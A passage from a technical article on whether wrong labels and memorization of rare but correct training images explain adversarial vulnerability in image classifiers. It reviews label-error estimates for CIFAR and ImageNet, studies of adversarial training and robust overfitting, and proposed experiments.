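Northcutt and colleagues also estimated how common wrong labels are in popular test sets. They used a method called confident learning, which flags an image when a network that has not trained on its label strongly prefers a different one. Five paid workers then looked at each flagged image, and the label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. The last column of this table shows how many training labels would be wrong if the training set had the same error rate:

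| Dataset | Test labels found to be wrong | Wrong training labels at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.15% | 90 of 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54% | 270 of 50,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.85% | about 2,900 of 50,000 |
| ImageNet | 5.83% | about 75,000 of 1.28 million |

These estimates are low in that the workers checked only flagged images, but they also count ambiguous pictures as errors. Of the 54 CIFAR-10 test labels that counted as wrong, only 18 had a majority for a single replacement label. For another 32, the workers did not reach a majority on any answer.

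A more recent check of the CIFAR training sets gives similar figures. Li and colleagues ran confident learning on 5,000 training images from each dataset, and it flagged 0.3% of the original CIFAR-10 labels and 4.6% of the original CIFAR-100 labels. Their own method flagged 0.2% and 1.0%. They count all of these as false alarms because they treat the original labels as correct, but some are probably real errors. The CIFAR-10 figures are all far below the 9% noise rate in the experiment with human labels.

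Estimates of ImageNet's label error rate have risen as the checks became more thorough. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images, which researchers normally use as the test set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Some of the other errors are subtle, such as a sidewinder labelled as the almost identical Saharan horned viper.

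*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports an estimate of about 20%. The figures differ partly because it is hard to say what counts as an error. A third of the validation images contain objects from more than one class, and the original dataset allows only one label per image.

The training labels matter more here because a network memorizes them, but researchers have checked them less carefully. According to *Flaws of ImageNet*, an earlier study found that a model's predictions agreed with about 90% of the training labels. Some of the other 10% must be the model's mistakes, and the model may also have agreed with some wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues make no claim about the training set, which differs from the validation set in several ways.

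### Whether an attacker can reach them

Measurements by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, make it possible to check how often an attacker could move a test image onto a mislabelled training image, as the theorems on noisy interpolation require. For every test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measured in the ℓ∞ norm with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset:

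| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance from a test image to a differently labelled training image |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes) | 0.005 | 0.224 |

Yang and colleagues used the labels as listed, so their search included mislabelled images. If a training picture of a dog has the label "cat", it counts as a differently labelled neighbour of every dog in the test set. In CIFAR-10, no differently labelled training image is closer than 0.220 to a test image, which is about 56 brightness levels out of 255, compared with the usual perturbation budget of 8 levels.

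Attacks that move a test image onto a mislabelled training image therefore explain none of the measured vulnerability on these datasets, apart from a few possible exceptions. One is a test image that has the same wrong label as a nearby training image, since the search would skip that pair. Another is a duplicated image whose copies have different labels, since the distance between them is zero. Before measuring, Yang and colleagues removed a handful of SVHN and Restricted ImageNet images that appeared twice with different labels or were extremely noisy. *Flaws of ImageNet* also mentions duplicates across the full training and validation sets.

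The distances also show that fitting the existing wrong labels doesn't have to make a classifier vulnerable. Yang and colleagues proved that if inputs with different labels are always at least $2r$ apart, some classifier gets all of them right under any attack of up to $r$. It measures the distance from an input $x$ to the set $X_c$ of inputs in each class $c$, and picks the closest:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_c\; \mathrm{dist}(x, X_c).$$

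Training images with different labels in CIFAR-10 are at least 0.212 apart. A classifier could therefore fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still resist adversarial changes of up to 0.106 (half that distance) to those images. This is more than three times the usual limit in attacks.

Wrong labels already in a dataset can still cause vulnerability if networks make errors far from the mislabelled images, as they seem to do when researchers add random label noise. Measuring pixel distances to the mislabelled images therefore cannot rule out these labels as a cause.

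### What happens when wrong labels are removed

Studies that remove suspect training labels usually measure only ordinary accuracy. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021) describes two earlier attempts that removed up to about 10% of the training images. Both raised a ResNet50's accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

The gains can be much larger when there is more noise. In 22 settings with artificial, human or web-collected wrong labels, Li and colleagues retrained networks without the images their method had flagged. Test accuracy rose in every setting, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of random images did not help. But a network with higher accuracy on ordinary images is not necessarily harder to attack.

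Both Lee and colleagues and *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) found that removing hard images from CIFAR-10 can make adversarially trained networks more robust. But they removed as many as 10,000 images, and at the error rates above, only a few hundred of those could have had wrong labels.

Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST to see which labels adversarial training leaves unfitted. An ordinary network fitted all the labels, while an adversarially trained one got 997 training examples wrong, 994 of which were mislabelled. Sanyal and colleagues take this as evidence that robust training avoids fitting noise. But randomizing 15% of the 60,000 labels would make about 8,100 of them wrong, so the adversarially trained network apparently still fitted most of the wrong labels. Adversarial training also has many other effects, so the result can't show how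 much removing the wrong labels would have helped.

None of these studies ran a direct test, which would compare the adversarial error of ordinary networks trained on a benchmark's original labels with that of networks trained on corrected ones.

### How much of the vulnerability wrong labels explain

The share of adversarial error that wrong labels explain at a budget $\rho$ can be defined as

$$\frac{R_{\mathrm{adv},\rho}(f_{\text{original}}) - R_{\mathrm{adv},\rho}(f_{\text{corrected}})}{R_{\mathrm{adv},\rho}(f_{\text{original}})},$$

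where $f_{\text{original}}$ is a network trained on the original labels and $f_{\text{corrected}}$ is the same kind of network trained on corrected ones.

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, this share is probably close to zero. Ordinary networks fail on almost every image at that budget, and they have enough other weaknesses that they would almost certainly still fail if every label were right. This holds even if wrong labels are harmful on their own, because correcting them does not protect an image when an attacker can use another weakness. As with added noise, any effect should be easiest to see at budgets near 1/255.

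A DenseNet121 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% random labels had an adversarial error of about 80%, which suggests a rough upper limit on how much human labelling errors explain at about that perturbation budget. Suppose the noise, which made about 9% of the labels wrong, caused all of this error. If the harm is proportional to the number of wrong labels, a labelling error rate of 0.54% would account for about 5 percentage points of adversarial error. Each new wrong label may do less harm than the one before, because some of the images it affects are already vulnerable. Allowing for this overlap raises the estimate to about 9 points.

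The true figure is probably lower, because the network would have been vulnerable even without the added noise and because human mistakes seem to do less harm than random ones. In Paleka and Sanyal's experiment, going from the original CIFAR-10 labels to labels with 9% human noise made little difference. If that change raised adversarial error by as much as five percentage points, 0.54% noise of the same kind would account for about 0.3 points.

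The original labels already contain a few hundred human mistakes. If these had already done most of the possible damage, adding more would make little difference, and human mistakes would wrongly appear harmless. They probably hadn't, because uniform random flips raised adversarial error well above its level with the original labels.

Other causes clearly matter too, since Crawford and colleagues made a network much more robust at 3/255 by altering CIFAR-10 images, without correcting any labels.

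The evidence therefore suggests that labelling errors explain at most a few per cent of adversarial vulnerability on CIFAR-10 at 1/255, and almost none at 8/255. MNIST has even fewer wrong labels, so they probably explain little there too, although MNIST networks can withstand much larger perturbations and nobody has done the same comparison.

The estimates for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are much less certain. If human mistakes were as harmful as random flips, and these datasets responded to noise as CIFAR-10 does, then by the same calculation a 6% labelling error rate could account for an adversarial error of about 66% at small perturbation budgets, and a 12% rate for about 88%. These figures are far too high if human mistakes are mostly harmless, but the evidence for that comes mainly from one experiment on CIFAR-10.

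### How to measure the share

An experiment on CIFAR-10 could start with several people checking all 50,000 training labels and 10,000 test labels. Researchers would then train many networks on each of four versions of the training set:

1. The original labels.
2. The corrected labels.
3. The original labels, without the images that had wrong labels.
4. The original labels, without the same number of correctly labelled images.

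The difference between the first two versions gives the share. The last two show whether removing wrong labels helps more than having less data. All the networks should face the same attacks on the same correctly labelled test images, at budgets from about 0.5/255 to 8/255. Recording the smallest perturbation that fools each network on each image would also help, because this can still grow when adversarial error stays near 100%.

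The effect on CIFAR-10 may be smaller than the variation between training runs. If adversarial error varies by about one percentage point from run to run, reliably detecting a difference of half a point would take around 60 networks per version. That is feasible, since Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks to measure memorization.

Adding human mistakes in stages would make their effect easier to see. The new CIFAR-10 labels come in versions with 9.0%, 17.2% and 40.2% of the labels wrong. Researchers could use random subsets of these mistakes to create lower noise rates, then use the whole curve to estimate the effect of the 0.5% error rate in the original labels. Repeating the experiment with uniform noise at the same rates would show how much less harmful each human mistake is than a random flip.

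ImageNet would be a more informative test because it has many more wrong labels. A hundred of its classes contain about 128,000 training images, roughly two and a half times as many as Volkov and colleagues relabelled. If 12% of the labels are wrong, about 15,000 in this subset would need correcting.

Human annotators would still need to check the labels, because automatic methods tend to miss the kinds of mistakes people make. On the human CIFAR-100 labels, Li and colleagues' method detected 54% of the mistakes that named a class from the wrong category, but only 28% of those that confused two classes in the same category. Removing only the detected mistakes would leave most of the mistakes within a category in place, so the experiment could underestimate their effect.

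## Does memorizing rare but correct examples cost robustness?

An ordinary network memorizes roughly 2,400 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and only about 270 of those 2,400 are likely to have wrong labels. If memorizing correctly labeled images also reduces robustness somewhat, the total loss from them could be larger than the loss from all the wrong labels. It would also be harder to avoid, because networks seem to need to memorize these images to classify accurately.

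### Why accuracy requires memorization

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class as a mixture of many kinds of example. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species seen from many angles. Some kinds are so rare that each appears only once among the $n$ training examples, and the rest of the data may provide no information about that example's label.

When a training set of $n$ examples contains only one example of some kind of input, memorizing it lowers test error by about $1/n$ if that kind makes up about $1/n$ of all inputs. If the example is an outlier whose kind will hardly ever appear again, memorizing it barely lowers test error. A learner can't distinguish the two cases from a single example, so it has to memorize the outliers too to be sure of memorizing the useful examples.

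The theorem puts a price on not doing so. Let $U$ be the number of training examples that are the only ones of their kind and that the learner still gets wrong after training. Averaged over the possible problems,

$$\text{test error} \;\geq\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1\,\mathbb{E}[U], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]},$$

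where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. A kind with frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the kinds that appear once.

Feldman calculates this for 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds, where the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Then $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the training examples are the only ones of their kind. With ten classes, the lowest possible test error is about 15%, and a learner that fits none of these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

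The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. When a kind appears only once, the listed label is usually still the best guess, though it may be wrong. Not fitting it raises test error by $\kappa$ times as much as it would without noise, where $\kappa$ is the difference between the probability that the listed label is right and that of the next most likely label. With two equally likely classes and 5% noise, $\kappa$ is 0.9. Memorizing every such example therefore lowers test error, even though memorizing the wrong labels among them does not help. If a mislabelled example has many others of its kind, the model can learn the right label from them, so memorizing the wrong one is unnecessary and may do harm.

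Feldman and Zhang looked for this effect in real networks. The influence of training example $i$ on test example $j$ is

$$\mathrm{infl}(A,S,i,j) = \Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j] \;-\; \Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x'_j)=y'_j],$$

which is the memorization score with a test example in place of the training example itself. On ImageNet, they found 1,641 pairs in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on only one training image. In most pairs, the two pictures looked alike.

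Removing the 32% of ImageNet images with the highest memorization scores lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The difference is modest, but the memorized set also contained mislabelled images, and removing those probably helped the network. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* suggests that memorizing rare examples also helps models handle new combinations of features.

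### Whether theory predicts a cost

The theorems on noisy interpolation predict no loss of robustness from memorizing correct labels. The errors in these theorems arise when an attacker moves an input onto a training example whose label is wrong for that input. If perturbations never change the true class, every input within reach of a correctly labelled example shares its class, so moving an input onto that example does not cause an error.

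The linear example with 100 flipped labels in 10,000 dimensions gives the opposite answer, because memorizing a label reduces robustness there whether or not the label is correct. If the 100 labels were all correct but the examples were atypical, with a first coordinate that looked like the other class's, the training data would be the same as before. The classifier would need the same extra weights to memorize these examples, and an ℓ∞ change of about 0.06 would still flip its output on a typical input.

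The answer for a real network depends on how it memorizes. Feldman and Zhang tried a version of their method that needed less computation because it retrained only the last layer, on top of features learned from the full dataset. This version failed completely to detect the memorized examples, which suggests that networks memorize mostly in their deeper features. Changes to those features could affect predictions on many other images.

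### What adversarial training leaves unfitted

Sanyal and colleagues argue that adversarial training gains some of its robustness by not memorizing rare examples. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with three ℓ2 budgets and measured its accuracy on unperturbed images:

| Accuracy on | Ordinary training | Budget of 0.25 | Budget of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 99.98% | 97.23% | 86.03% |
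| Test images | 95.25% | 92.77% | 81.62% |

At the largest budget, the network left about 7,000 training images unfitted. Since only a few hundred CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, nearly all of these images must have been labeled correctly. Training images that an adversarially trained network got wrong, but an ordinary network got right, had higher memorization scores than the average for their class. The test images it got wrong also tended to depend heavily on one training image. Sanyal and colleagues matched several misclassified test images with very similar training images that the network had also failed to fit.

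They saw the same behaviour in two dimensions, with two classes made up of circles of different sizes. Ordinary networks classified every circle correctly, but their boundaries ran very close to many of them. Adversarially trained networks ignored the smallest circles and kept their boundaries further from the rest.

However, the accuracy figures do not show that adversarially trained networks memorize less overall. Feldman points out that the average memorization score equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. This gap is 4.7 percentage points for the ordinary network (the source of the figure of 2,400 images) and 4.5 and 4.4 points for the other two.

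Adversarial training increases the number of images that the network cannot infer from the others. The ordinary network would get about 4.75% of images wrong if they were not in its training set, and it memorizes practically all of these. After adversarial training with a budget of 1.0, the share rises to about 18.4%, and the network memorizes only about a quarter of those images. The drop in test accuracy could therefore come mainly from weaker general features, and only partly from a failure to memorize.

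The MNIST experiment with random labels is also weak evidence that adversarial training avoids memorization, since the network still fitted nearly 90% of the wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues found 997 training examples that the network did not fit, and only three of them were among the roughly 51,000 that had kept their original labels. On MNIST, at least, adversarial training neglected hardly any rare correct examples.

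### Robust overfitting

A model can memorize much more when adversarial training runs for longer. In robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues reported in 2020, accuracy under attack on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls, while the same measure on training images continues to rise.

Lee and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. When the learning rate dropped at the 100th pass through the data, accuracy under attack began to rise on the 10,000 hardest training images and fall quickly on the test images. It did not change on the 10,000 easiest training images. The fall in test accuracy was steeper with larger perturbation budgets. In ordinary training, test accuracy barely fell after the same point.

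Memorizing atypical training images under attack also does little for robustness on similar test images. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021), about 40% of images had a memorization score above 0.15. By the end of adversarial training, a ResNet18 classified about 80% of these atypical training images correctly under attack, and a wider network about 100%. Memorization improved ordinary accuracy on atypical test images, but accuracy under attack stayed at around 10% throughout training.

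Other researchers have linked robust overfitting to memorization. As Lee and colleagues recount, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues showed in 2021 that some forms of adversarial training can fit completely random labels, and suggested that memorizing the labels of hard examples causes robust overfitting. Chengyu Dong and colleagues (2022) attributed robust overfitting to label noise, which adversarial training can introduce when a perturbed image no longer quite matches its original label. If either explanation is right, robustness should improve when the network has fewer hard labels to fit.

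### Removing the hardest images

Lee and colleagues tested this prediction by removing either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images from CIFAR-10 and training adversarially on the rest, with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255:

| Training images | Ordinary test accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

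Removing the hardest images from the training set lowered ordinary accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, as the long-tail argument would suggest, but raised accuracy under attack by about 1.6 points. The smaller training set cannot explain this gain, since removing the easiest images made the network less robust.

Wrong labels cannot explain much of it either, because they make up at most a few per cent of the 10,000 hardest images. These images also work well for ordinary training. A network trained only on them reached 77.60% test accuracy, almost the same as the 78.46% of one trained on the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on only the hardest images gave 8.68% accuracy under attack, which is worse than guessing, while the easiest gave 39.56%.

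The experiment with corrupted labels gives the most direct comparison between correct and wrong labels. At the end of training, accuracy under attack was 48.81% without the 5,000 hardest images, 46.07% when they were included with their original labels, and 45.67% when they were included with random labels. Fitting the correct labels therefore lowered accuracy by about 2.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the drop of about 3.1 points from fitting random ones.

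Lee and colleagues also checked that the network was memorizing these images. Its accuracy under attack on the 5,000 hardest images reached 100% when they were in the training set but was 0% when they were left out, whereas the easiest images kept much of their accuracy even when left out. The 0% is partly to be expected, since the images were chosen for being hard to get right. The 100% is more informative, because it shows that adversarial training can make a network resist attacks on images whose labels it cannot infer.

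The benefit of removing hard images is usually small and depends on the dataset and the attack. When Lee and colleagues removed only the hardest 10% of each training set, accuracy under a strong attack rose by 0.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 on CIFAR-100, 5.7 on SVHN and less than 0.1 on STL-10, another set of photographs. Under ordinary PGD, accuracy fell slightly on every dataset except SVHN.

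Part of the gain may also come from changing the balance between classes, because some classes, such as cats and birds, contain more hard images than others. With TRADES, another form of adversarial training, removing the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under attack by about 0.6 points. When the same number of images was removed from each class, the gain was only 0.1 points.

It may be possible to make networks more robust without removing hard images from the training data. Lee and colleagues kept all the images but softened each label in proportion to the image's difficulty, so the network was not trained to be fully confident about the hardest ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 51.80% to 54.03%, a larger gain than from removing images, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 87%. Softening all the labels equally had almost no effect. The harm therefore seems to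 come from training the network to be certain about images it cannot classify robustly.

### A model of memorization features

Lee and colleagues also built a simple model of this harm. It has two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each input has one robust feature $x_0$, several fragile features $x_1,\dots,x_d$, and a "memorization feature" $x_{d+1}$. Here $\mathcal N(a,1)$ is a Gaussian with mean $a$ and variance 1:

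| Feature | Normal example | Hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | N(ηy, 1) | 0 |
| Each fragile feature | N(βηy, 1) | N(βηy, 1) |
| Memorization | 0 | N(ηy, 1) in training, N(βηy, 1) in testing |

In this model, $\eta$ is the strength of a feature, not the label noise rate. The attacker can change each feature by up to $\rho$, with $\beta\eta < \rho < \eta$. This is enough to reverse the sign of a fragile feature's average value, but not a robust feature's. The memorization feature looks robust on the training examples but is fragile on new ones.

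Adversarial training on $m$ normal and $n$ hard examples gives the fragile features no weight and divides the weight between the other two features in the ratio $m:n$. Lee and colleagues proved that as $n$ grows, accuracy under attack falls on both normal and hard test examples. Ordinary accuracy falls on normal examples and rises on hard ones. If normal examples are much more common, ordinary accuracy rises overall, which matches the trade-off in their experiments.

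The result for normal examples holds only if the classifier favours one class by adding a nonzero constant to its output, and there is no reason to do this when the classes are symmetric. Without the constant, the formula gives the same accuracy on normal examples however many hard examples there are.

But the formula also allows the attacker to change only the robust feature of a normal example. If the attacker can change the memorization feature too, accuracy under attack without the constant becomes

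$$\Phi\left(\eta - \rho - \rho\,\frac{n}{m}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With $\eta = 2$ and $\rho = 1$, accuracy under attack is 84% when there are no hard examples and 77% when they make up a fifth of the training set. As in the example with 100 flipped labels, the network puts weight on a direction that is useful only for memorizing, and the attacker then exploits that direction on ordinary inputs.

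### Images that a network cannot learn robustly

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, used a stricter test to identify hard images. They trained 60 networks of each size on CIFAR-10, using six robust training methods, and stopped each network at its peak accuracy under attack. They called a training image unlearnable if all 60 networks got it wrong. There were 8,979 such images for a small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for a ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the largest network, a WRN-34-10. Even 1,559 is several times the likely number of wrong labels, so most of these images must be correctly labelled but too hard for a network of that size to classify robustly.

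They then proved that a few such examples can ruin robustness. In their model, each input consists of several patches, one containing a signal and the others only random noise. For learnable examples, the signal is a pattern $u$, with a plus or minus sign for the class. For unlearnable examples, it is a different pattern $v$, which the network is assumed to be unable to detect. The network has two layers and learns by adversarial training. If every training example is learnable, the network's adversarial error on new learnable inputs goes to zero. If a few are unlearnable, its adversarial error is at least about one half.

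Both networks first learn to use $u$. The loss on the learnable examples then becomes so small that they stop affecting the weights, but the loss on the unlearnable examples stays high. Since the network can't detect $v$, it can lower this loss only by memorizing the random noise in those examples' other patches. An attacker can later add the memorized noise to a new input and overpower the signal $u$.

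At most a constant number of unlearnable examples is needed, however large the training set is. But the theorem requires the number of dimensions to be at least on the order of the square of the number of training examples, which for CIFAR-10 would be 2.5 billion. The attacks in training also change only the signal patch, while those in testing can change every patch, so adversarial training in this model never penalizes the network for relying on memorized noise. If the training attacks changed every patch too, the network might memorize less noise or take longer to memorize it.

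Experiments on CIFAR-10 support the general idea. Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones and trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially. Robust overfitting worsened as the share of unlearnable images grew.

They also studied adversarial distillation, in which a network learns to match the predictions of a robust "teacher" network on perturbed images. One teacher made confident predictions on the unlearnable images, and another made uncertain ones. Across five distillation methods, accuracy under attack fell 7.2 percentage points between its peak and the end of training with the confident teacher, and 0.5 points with the uncertain one. Final accuracy under attack averaged 40.7% and 50.6%, respectively. Ordinary accuracy was about the same, at 84.3% and 85.1%.

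This difference is much larger than the gain from removing hard images, but the two teachers may also have differed on the other images, so the unlearnable ones may not account for all of it. It is consistent with the results from softened labels, since in both cases the networks became more robust when they were not trained to make confident predictions on the hardest images.

### How large the cost is

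In adversarial training, memorizing hard but correct examples seems to reduce robustness somewhat. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, removing the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images lowered adversarial error from 48.2% to 46.6%. Robust overfitting can raise adversarial error by several times as much, though early stopping prevents much of that increase. The effect of memorization also depends on the budget. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, removing the hardest 10% of images raised accuracy under attack by 0.7 percentage points at 4/255 but lowered it by 0.3 points at 2/255.

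This pattern does not establish that the cost disappears in ordinary training, where the budget is zero, because the budget in these experiments applied to both training and testing. Lee and colleagues also give no figures for ordinary networks under attack. At 8/255, an ordinary network fails on almost every image, so any effect would be invisible.

Memorizing rare but correct examples could in principle greatly reduce robustness at a perturbation budget near 1/255. The ordinary ResNet-50 memorized the equivalent of about 2,400 images, of which at least 2,100 probably had correct labels. If each of these did as much harm as a randomly flipped label, they would account for an adversarial error of about 53% by the earlier calculation, compared with 9% for the wrong labels.

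The true figure is probably much lower. A correct label does not cause errors in the region around its own image, and any errors that spread from an atypical image may affect few ordinary ones. An ordinary network also has to memorize fewer images, because it can use fragile features to classify many that are hard to learn robustly.

Paleka and Sanyal's network fitted about 4,500 human labeling mistakes on CIFAR-10 and remained almost as robust as before. But people tend to mislabel atypical images, and the network may have memorized many of those even when their labels were right. If so, changing the labels would have little effect even if memorizing the images harmed robustness. Lee and colleagues saw this in adversarial training, where random labels on the hardest images made almost no difference but removing the images helped.

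Researchers could test whether memorizing rare but correct examples reduces robustness by removing the 2,400 correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images with the highest memorization scores and then training networks as usual. They could compare these networks with others trained after removing 2,400 random images, using attacks at budgets between 0.5/255 and 2/255. Feldman and Zhang have already computed memorization scores for CIFAR-10, so the experiment would need little more than ordinary training runs.
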